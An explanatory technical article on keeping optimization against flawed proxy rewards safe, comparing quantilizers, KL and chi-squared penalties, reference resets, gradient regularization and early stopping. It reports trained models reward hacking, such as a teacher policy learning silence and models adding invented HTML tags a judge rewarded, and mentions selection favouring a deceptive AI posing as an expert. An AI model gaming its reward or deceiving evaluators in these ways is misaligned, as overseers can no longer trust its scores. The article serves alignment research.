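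They tried the idea on a small grid with one false square, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9. Every other square was worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizing agent, at three thresholds, with two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One version nearly always took the move it rated highest, and the other, called softmax, mixed in lower-rated moves more freely. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs:

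| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizing agent, lowest to highest | Expected from a uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05–0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.72 |

The last column follows from the setup, because all three thresholds let in only the goals and the false square. The results for two and four goals fit that column well. With one goal, two of the three thresholds gave far less than they should have, at 0.05 and 0.13, so the agent can't have been choosing evenly there. Results also varied widely between runs because each run ended on either a goal or the worthless false square, and a bound on the average doesn't prevent a single run from failing completely.

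Softmax did badly because many choices can lead to the same false reward. If one door leads to a room with a real reward of 0.99 and nine doors lead to a room with a false reward of 1, picking a door at random leads to the false room 90% of the time, while picking a room at random does so half the time. A quantilizer that picks at random from its highest-scoring policies has the same problem if most of those policies get their reward from one false state. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a more general agent that chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states, but they consider it impractical because it has to evaluate every policy.

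### Where does a trusted base distribution come from?

A safe base distribution is easy to find if it doesn't have to be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and lies there, and is harmless because causing a catastrophe takes competence. A quantilizer with this robot's behavior as its base distribution would need an extremely small q to do anything worthwhile, and the bound would then allow an extremely large increase in risk.

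The protection depends on how rare success is compared with disaster. Suppose one base plan in a million is disastrous. If one plan in 100 solves the task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is enough, and the risk is at most one in 10,000. If only one plan in 100,000 solves it, the designer needs q = 0.00001, and the risk could be as high as 10%.

Adam Jermyn's 2022 essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human writing as the base distribution. One could prompt the model to describe how a good and capable person would carry out a task, draw many answers and keep one of the best. Jermyn warns that the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good, and that stronger selection favors answers that a human would be unlikely to give, such as those of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer gains power only by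 becoming more dangerous, and that drawing 1/q answers takes a lot of computation for a small gain.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than other ways of optimizing, not safer than the model they draw from. The commenter saw them as suited to tasks that need only light selection from a safe distribution, and suggested training a second model on the selected answers to reduce the number of draws needed. But the commenter considered an unsafe training distribution a more serious problem than the selection. That seems right, since the bound is a multiple of the base distribution's risk.

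The base distribution also provides protection that a satisficer lacks. A satisficer, which seeks only a good enough score, might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to do this as an agent that samples from the base distribution, so it will rarely do so if such power-seeking plans are rare in that distribution.

### What happens over many steps

The cap applies to each random choice, so the caps multiply when an agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, a single action can become at most 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, but a sequence of ten actions can become up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely.

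For example, an agent types ten digits, and the base distribution picks each digit uniformly at random. One ten-digit code triggers a disaster, so the base risk is one in ten billion. If the code's next digit scores highest on the proxy at each step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses one digit at a time will always pick it, because a single digit makes up the whole top tenth. The agent then types the code with certainty, even though each digit was only ten times as likely as under the base distribution.

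The remedy is to quantilize once, over the complete sequence. With q = 0.1, the risk of typing the code is then at most one in a billion. For a language model, this means choosing among whole answers instead of tokens. If an agent has to react to events, the designer must quantilize over whole policies, which specify in advance what to do in every situation. Policies are much harder to draw and score than single actions. The designer also needs a smaller q to get the same improvement at every step, so the remedy loses much of the gain that made step-by-step quantilizing attractive.

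Step-by-step quantilizing is less dangerous when the harm of each action doesn't depend on the others. If ten separate decisions each have an average hidden harm of 1 under the base distribution, the average total is 10, and quantilizing each decision with q = 0.1 raises it to at most 100. But it is hard to know whether the harms are separate. An engineer who checked each typed digit on its own would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from the digits in combination.

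Even when decisions are separate, the risk of at least one disaster grows as more are made. If each decision has a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the overall risk reaches 63% after a thousand independent decisions.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with very little output?

One critic argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. In a long list of actions drawn at random from the base distribution, an action from the top fraction q appears on average once every 1/q entries. A maximizer can therefore usually identify one by its position in the list, using about log₂(1/q) bits, or about ten bits for q = 1/1000. Conversely, n bits can describe only about 2ⁿ strategies. If the base distribution favors short descriptions, the best of these strategies has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with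 q near 2⁻ⁿ will do just as well. Since many safety researchers had already judged that limiting an AI's output was not enough, the critic considered quantilizers a failure.

The equivalence concerns how high a proxy score each agent can reach, not how much harm it can do. With ten bits, a maximizer can choose from a list of about a thousand entries. Choosing among plans by careful engineers is far less dangerous than choosing among programs written to cause damage. The second half of the argument also relies on a base distribution that favors short descriptions, whereas a quantilizer is supposed to use one that people have reason to trust.

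A maximizer that chooses from a list of n random base actions is doing best-of-n sampling, so it can't make any action more than n times as likely. The critic was right that the two agents are closely related, but this is because both draw their options from the base distribution. The argument does show that a cautious quantilizer performs little selection, since even a q of one in a million corresponds to only about 20 bits.

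### Relatives of quantilizers in language models

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But building one from a language model is simple, at least for single answers. The model first generates a sample of answers, which is used to estimate the proxy score that marks the top fraction q. It then generates more answers until one exceeds that score, which takes 1/q further draws on average. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this exact rule in a language model while measuring harm that the proxy score doesn't capture, but several papers study similar rules.

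*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) bases its analysis on *rejection sampling*, a general way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. The method draws an answer from the reference policy and computes the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the reference policy. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to that ratio divided by a threshold M, or always accepts it if the ratio is above M. If no ratio is above M, the accepted answers follow the target policy exactly. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that otherwise the method treats every ratio above M as if it were M. A quantilizer is the special case in which the ratio is 1/q for the top fraction q of answers and zero for the rest, with M = 1/q.

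Some methods limit the average ratio instead of the highest one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks in which an imperfect checker marks each answer right or wrong. An average limit is easier to satisfy but protects less against rare answers. If the checker accepts 1% of the reference policy's answers, a cap of 10 on every answer's ratio limits accepted answers to 10% of the output, while a limit of 10 on the average ratio allows about 31% under the paper's formula. A harmful loophole that the checker accepts could then become about 31 times as common, instead of 10. In theory and in tests with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, Mukherjee and colleagues found that rejection sampling suits tight limits better and best-of-n suits loose ones.

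*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the same concern as Taylor, that a reward model may be accurate only on typical answers from the model it judges. It changes the score instead of the way an answer is chosen, subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that look unfamiliar and then picking the highest score as usual. This can remove a bad answer that a quantilizer would keep, but only if the method detects that the answer is unusual. A quantilizer's cap on probabilities still holds when a bad answer goes undetected.

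*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies the same concern in robotics, in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate movements grew, choosing the highest-scoring one increasingly favored candidates whose scores were too optimistic. One remedy it examines is soft best-of-n, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates and, according to the paper, has reduced reward hacking in language models. Like a quantilizer, spreading the choice can limit how much more likely any movement becomes. With 75 candidates, always taking the top score can make a movement up to 75 times as likely as under the original model. If no candidate has more than a one-in-five chance of being chosen, that limit falls to 15 times.

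## What does a KL penalty protect against in language model training?

A KL penalty lowers the training objective when a policy favors answers that the reference policy would rarely give. This keeps training from collapsing onto a few answers and limits the damage from moderate errors in the reward. It protects poorly against rare but extreme errors, and against bad behavior that is already fairly likely under the reference policy. Developers still use it with learned reward models, which are easy to exploit, but many drop it when a program can check the answers.

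### The penalized objective and its solution

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=E_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where r(y) is the proxy score of answer y. Training software estimates the penalty from the answers the model writes. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, multiplies it by β and subtracts the result from the reward. An answer that is now 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy costs 6.9β. With β = 0.05, that is only 0.35 points of reward.

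Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the solution by combining the two terms into one. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

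The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. It is obtained by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the reference policy never gives therefore still has probability zero under π\*.

Applied to the invented example of the four kinds of summary, the formula gives these results:

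| β | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | True value | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from reference | 0 | 1.81 | 5.25 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.30 | 5.97 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 2.67 | 6.49 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.96 | 6.81 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 3.27 | 5.10 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 6.71 | 3.98 | 0.12 | 98% |

The true score peaks at 6.81 near β = 0.5, slightly below what best-of-10 or a quantilizer with q = 0.1 achieves. At about the same proxy score, that quantilizer produces less gibberish because it weights everything in the top tenth equally. The exponential adds more weight for every extra point of reward, and in this example the last point comes from gibberish.

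### Rewards of 0 or 1

Many training runs give a reward of 1 to an answer that passes a check, such as a correct final number, and 0 to any other. Let p be the reference policy's pass rate. Before rescaling, the solution multiplies the probability of passing answers by e<sup>1/β</sup> and leaves failing ones alone, so

$$Z=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta},\qquad p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Since Z is at least 1, no answer becomes more than e<sup>1/β</sup> times as likely. Dividing the new pass rate by the new failure rate gives

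$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so the logarithm of the odds of success rises by exactly 1/β, whatever the starting point. At β = 0.5 the odds grow by a factor of 7.39. A 20% pass rate means odds of 0.25, which become 1.85, or a pass rate of about 65%.

| Pass rate before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
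| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 96% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

The same β thus allows a large improvement on a problem of medium difficulty and very little on a hard one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves the formula for the β that produces a 90% pass rate. This β is 0.23 for a model that starts at 10%, 0.45 for one that starts at 50%, and infinite for one already at 90%. The paper therefore argues for setting a target pass rate, which means the same thing for every model.

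Training algorithms often rescale rewards, which changes exactly how much the pass rate rises. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. With 0/1 rewards and a KL penalty, the pass rate converges to a value above the reference policy's.

### How the cap compares with a quantilizer's

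With a 0/1 reward, the ideal penalized policy is itself a quantilizer. It makes all passing answers more likely by one common factor and all failing answers less likely by another, as a quantilizer does if it treats tied answers equally. The matching fraction is

$$q=p+(1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}.$$

For p = 0.2 and β = 0.5, this is 0.31, so no answer becomes more than 3.2 times as likely, compared with the general limit of 7.4.

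Because q is always above p, no answer can become more than 1/p times as likely, however small β is. This limit matters because the other one, e<sup>1/β</sup>, soon becomes too large to be useful as β shrinks. At β = 0.05, it is about 485 million. The 1/p limit is reassuring on an easy problem, but on one that the reference policy solves once in a thousand tries, a harmful loophole that passes the check could become almost a thousand times as common.

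Both limits describe the ideal solution with some penalty, however small. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes is equally good, including one that uses the same loophole every time.

When scores are graded, the KL penalty's cap depends on the scale of the scores, unlike a quantilizer's cap of 1/q. If rewards span a range of R, the penalty's cap is e<sup>R/β</sup>. In the summaries example, R is 3, so the cap at β = 0.5 is about 403, although gibberish becomes only 18 times as common. Many reward models have no fixed highest score, so a designer who chooses β for one of them cannot state a cap in advance.

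### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and the solution is the posterior. When β is large, the reward counts as weak evidence and the policy changes only a little. As β approaches zero, the reward overrides nearly everything the model learned before.

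This reading explains a benefit the penalty would have even if the reward were perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, or to several if they tie. A story-writing model would tell the same story every time. Korbak and colleagues list earlier experiments in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing reward made text less fluent or less varied. They also point out that a model can express uncertainty if it keeps a full range of answers, but not if it has only one.

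The Bayesian view doesn't fix a bad reward, since updating on false evidence leads to a false posterior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this view also gives little help in choosing β.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

In their experiment with the gold reward model, Gao and colleagues also tried a range of penalty weights when training policies against a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, whatever its weight. A heavier penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, so they compare its effect to early stopping.

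The penalized policies did have higher proxy scores at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. This matches the derivation, in which the ideal penalized policy has the highest proxy score possible for its divergence. In this experiment, the higher proxy scores brought no increase in true reward.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which already penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy. This slows the drift from the starting policy, so even their runs "without a penalty" had some restraint. The built-in penalty also seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one, for reasons they could not explain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) nevertheless draws the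 general lesson that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

More recent results are less clear-cut. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to follow instructions and stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training. They then measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a model's answers to a set of reference answers:

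| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty added 4 to 9 points to runs that already stopped early. It should have added little there if it were only a way of stopping early. The table doesn't compare policies at equal divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, and GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preferences used in training. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the 2022 finding always holds.

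### Rare, enormous errors

The penalty averages a logarithm over the policy's answers, so a policy can make a very rare answer millions of times as likely while barely increasing the penalty, provided it still gives the answer rarely. Kwa and colleagues proved that this makes the penalty ineffective when the reference policy's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning one that falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

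To see how, suppose that the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Now raise the probability of exceeding some high threshold t to 10/t, and scale down everything else in proportion. The rewards above the threshold average 1.5t, so the average reward rises by about 15 wherever the threshold is. The cost falls as the threshold rises:

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, tail of 1/t³ | KL divergence, exponential tail |
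|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The last column repeats the calculation for rewards that exceed t with probability e<sup>−t</sup>. The average reward rises by about 10, and each point of increase requires about 1 nat of KL divergence at every threshold.

The heavy-tailed policy in the bottom row behaves almost the same as the reference policy, but it produces an answer with an extremely high score once in 100,000 answers. If that score is an error, the designers have gained nothing, even though the proxy score improves greatly and the KL divergence is small. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the true value has a light tail, its gain must shrink to zero as the divergence does. The exponential formula also fails with a heavy-tailed proxy, because Z is infinite for every β and the penalized objective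 has no maximum.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value do much less harm. If the reward is true value plus error, then exp(reward/β) is exp(true value/β) times exp(error/β), and the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true values. At a given β, the policy gets the same average true value as it would with a perfect reward, but its KL divergence is higher.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which might still raise the true value. They worry more about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the easiest way to raise the reward further may then be to make the rare errors more extreme and let ordinary quality fall. Capping the reward prevents this problem but can create another.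 For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

Two open-source reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, gave scores that mostly looked close to normally distributed, both for random strings of tokens and for text from a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But that string was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore don't seem to allow the trick in the table, which gains a lot of reward with little KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings, and a light tail in the reward only suggests that the reward's errors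 also have a light tail.

### Penalizing the chi-squared divergence

A different penalty closes this gap. The chi-squared divergence between a policy and its reference is

$$\chi^2=E_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1.$$

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as 1,000 in the chi-squared divergence and as 6.9 in the KL divergence. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100,000 and then to 100 million, while the KL divergence falls toward zero.

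Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used it to prove a guarantee. Let r now be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

In standardized units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. The policy's average error equals the average, under the reference policy, of the error times (π/π<sub>ref</sub> − 1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that is at most √χ². Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution, √(1 − r²) · √χ², from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound. A small KL divergence doesn't limit the average error in this way, because an error with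 variance 1 can still have a heavy tail, and the policy's average error can then be very large even when the KL divergence is close to zero.

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 1.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4 has a true gain of at least 0.75. If further training raises the proxy gain to 5 and the divergence to 100, the bound becomes negative and no longer guarantees any improvement. Designers can estimate r by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's answers, and then check whether the bound is still positive. But Laidlaw and colleagues say that it may never be positive for a useful policy.

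They compared penalties in several simulated tasks, with five runs for each setting. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better, at the best penalty weight for each method:

| | Language model | Glucose control (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL, on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
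| Chi-squared, on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| Chi-squared, on situations and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 | −1.15 |

For the language model, either penalty turned a large loss into a small gain. The difference between the two gains is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty, so the evidence that the chi-squared penalty works better here is weak. Results with the chi-squared penalty did vary less from run to run.

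The choice of which distributions to compare mattered more. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less at each step hardly changes the distribution of actions but eventually moves patients far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in that distribution failed to improve on the reference policy, while penalizing changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurs worked much better. Unlike a chatbot that writes a single answer, an agent that takes many steps can go wrong through small changes that add up, which is much the same reason that quantilizing each step separately is unsafe.

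### When the reference policy is an imitation

Designers usually trust human behavior and use a model trained to imitate it as the reference policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to the imitator doesn't keep a policy close to the people it imitates. An imitator with limited data has to give some probability even to things people would never do. A policy can then do those things as often as the imitator would without any KL penalty, although its divergence from the people is infinite.

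Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has a modified version that fits all past data equally well. It makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the modified version has at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the original's weight, so a policy can follow it with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. That limit doesn't shrink with more training data, which only uses up the simple events that have never happened, and does so extremely slowly.

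Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. In their simulation, Mixtral wrote a student's lines and a trained policy wrote a teacher's. The teacher's reward increased with how positive a sentiment model rated the student's replies. They limited the trained policy's total KL divergence from the reference policy, Mixtral, to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

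With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty line from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the teacher could reliably collect that reward when both stayed silent. Switching to silence used up much of the budget early in the conversation, but staying silent after that added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

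A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy can consist entirely of behavior that the reference policy shows about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the trained policy was further from human behavior than from the reference policy. Making the conversations longer without raising the total KL budget lowered the divergence per token but did not make silence any less frequent. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

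The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem assumes that the behavior is simple because it maximizes reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model, and an agent that is often uncertain would often ask for help.

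### Where developers keep the penalty and where they drop it

The KL penalty remains standard with learned reward models, but developers differ on whether to use it when a program checks the answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. All four sets of experiments listed in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ran without it. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) studied an image-generation model whose developers had trained it with a small KL penalty, although an object detector checked every image.

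Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on grade-school math problems show why the kind of reward matters. In one version, a fixed rule compared the final answer with the correct one and also rewarded proper formatting. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded the answers. These are the shares of test problems solved correctly:

| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
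|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the smaller model scored 8 points lower with the penalty than without it, and the penalty made almost no difference to the larger model. With the judge, removing the penalty cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models trained without the penalty had learned to add extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded.

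Another reason to drop the penalty is that it limits improvement on hard problems, which are often the ones developers most want a model to learn. By the formula for 0/1 rewards, a problem with a 1% pass rate can reach only 6.9% at β = 0.5. Even without a penalty, a model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to its starting point, because it learns from answers it already gives. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which a model's loss of older skills closely tracked its KL divergence from the starting model, with an R² of 0.96. Training on the model's own answers kept both low. A team that drops the penalty can still measure the divergence as a warning that the model may be losing other abilities.

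A checkable reward is still a proxy. When Bhatnagar compared the trained image model with best-of-16 from the original, a detector similar to the one used in training measured almost twice the advantage that people saw in the same images. Training can go wrong even when the rule is reliable. On a set of harder math problems, Ackermann and colleagues found that a model trained without a penalty kept improving slightly on the easiest fifth of questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. He, Qu and colleagues argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) that the penalty should be decided task by task and can sometimes be left out.

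### Moving the reference policy

A third option is a *reference reset*, which keeps the penalty but replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy after a set number of steps. In theory this only weakens the penalty, since i rounds at weight β have the same ideal solution as one round at β/i. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.5, one round raises a 20% pass rate to 65%, and a second raises it to 93%, the same as one round at β = 0.25. The second round also raises the limit on how much more likely an answer can become, from 7.4 times its original probability to 55 times.

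Resets did better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate gold reward model to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. With resets, the win rate rose from 54% to 70% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter model, and from 69% to 76% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A fourth model stayed at about 82%. No fixed penalty weight matched the resets on the 1-billion-parameter model, even when the researchers compared gold scores at the same distance from the starting policy.

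He and colleagues moved the reference policy gradually, by penalizing divergence from both the starting policy and the current one. This amounts to a single penalty on divergence from a blend of the two. A large language model judge rated the resulting answers better than those from standard PPO in 59% of comparisons.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the success of resets to what happened late in each round. After the reward stopped rising, the gradient of the proxy score kept shrinking as the policy settled in a region where small changes to its weights hardly affected that score. The reward model also became more accurate on the policy's answers during this phase, so the next round had a better starting point.

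*Gradient regularization* directly favors flat regions of the objective by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the gradient. The argument is that similar answers should have similar true value, so if the proxy score jumps between two nearly identical answers, the jump is probably an error. A policy that depends on that jump is on a narrow peak in the proxy score. The formal proof covers continuous actions, not text.

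In the instruction-following experiment, gradient regularization without a KL penalty gave win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for the three model sizes, better than the KL penalty each time. On the grade-school math problems, it reached 56% and 76% with the rule and 41% and 68% with the judge. The second gradient calculation it needs added only about 90 milliseconds to steps that took more than 7 seconds. The main risk is a proxy that is wrong over a wide, smooth region. Gradient regularization might then lead the policy into that region, where a small gradient would be falsely reassuring.

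The flatness that Ackermann and colleagues measure is different from a flat performance curve. It is how little the *proxy* score changes when the model's weights are nudged in any of a huge number of directions, whereas a performance curve follows the *true* score along a single path. Where the true score peaks, the proxy score is usually still climbing, so its gradient isn't zero. The proxy score can also be very flat around a policy that always writes the same gibberish, because small changes to the weights leave both the gibberish and its high score intact. A designer therefore can't use a small gradient to estimate how much true performance would be lost by stopping sooner.

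## When should optimization be stopped early?

Ideally, training would stop when performance on the true objective peaks, but a designer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when that happens. For reinforcement learning, one rule provably stops training before true reward can fall, as long as the designer knows how far the proxy may be from the true objective. In tests, stopping by this rule lost between 10% and 44% of true reward on average, depending on the task. With language models, a simpler approach is to save copies of the model during training, score them with an independent measure and keep the best.

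### Why true reward can start to fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the fall in true reward geometrically. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its situation and action.

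If the entries are coordinates, each policy is a point in space. All the possible policies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions. It has faces because no policy can take an action less than 0% of the time.

A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true objective's, moving a policy in the proxy's direction inside the polytope also increases the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't go further in that direction. Optimization then moves it along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

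Suppose a customer support agent handles equal numbers of billing calls and complaints. Let x be the share of billing calls on which it checks the account, and y the share of complaints on which it offers a refund. The possible policies form a square. The proxy is a customer rating, 2x + y, but the true value is 3x − y because most of the refunds are unjustified. The directions in which the proxy and the true value increase fastest are 45° apart. Training starts in the middle of the square and raises x twice as fast as y until x reaches 1. From then on, only y can increase.

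| | x | y | Proxy (2x + y) | True value if 3x − y | True value if x + 3y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Turn | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The true value rises until the turn and then falls. The last column shows a different true objective, for a company whose refunds keep good customers. This objective is also 45° from the proxy, but its value rises until the end.

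Reaching a face therefore doesn't always make true reward fall. In the example, the proxy's direction is about 27° from a line perpendicular to the face, so true reward can fall only if the true objective is more than about 27° from the proxy. A path usually reaches many faces. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases from one stretch of the steepest path to the next, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as training continues.

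The true objective has a pointed peak in this example, so stopping 10% short of it loses 10% of the gain, compared with 1% or less under the laws that Gao and colleagues fitted. Training methods that keep some randomness in the policy make the peak rounder.

### The stopping rule

Suppose the designer knows that the true objective is at most an angle θ from the proxy. If the next step is at an angle a to the proxy, it may be at an angle of up to a + θ to the true objective. If a + θ is more than 90°, the step could lower true reward. The designer can work out a from how much proxy score the step gains for the distance it moves. Training should therefore stop as soon as

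$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|R\|,$$

where J is the average proxy score, η is the occupancy measure and R is the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem is correct.)

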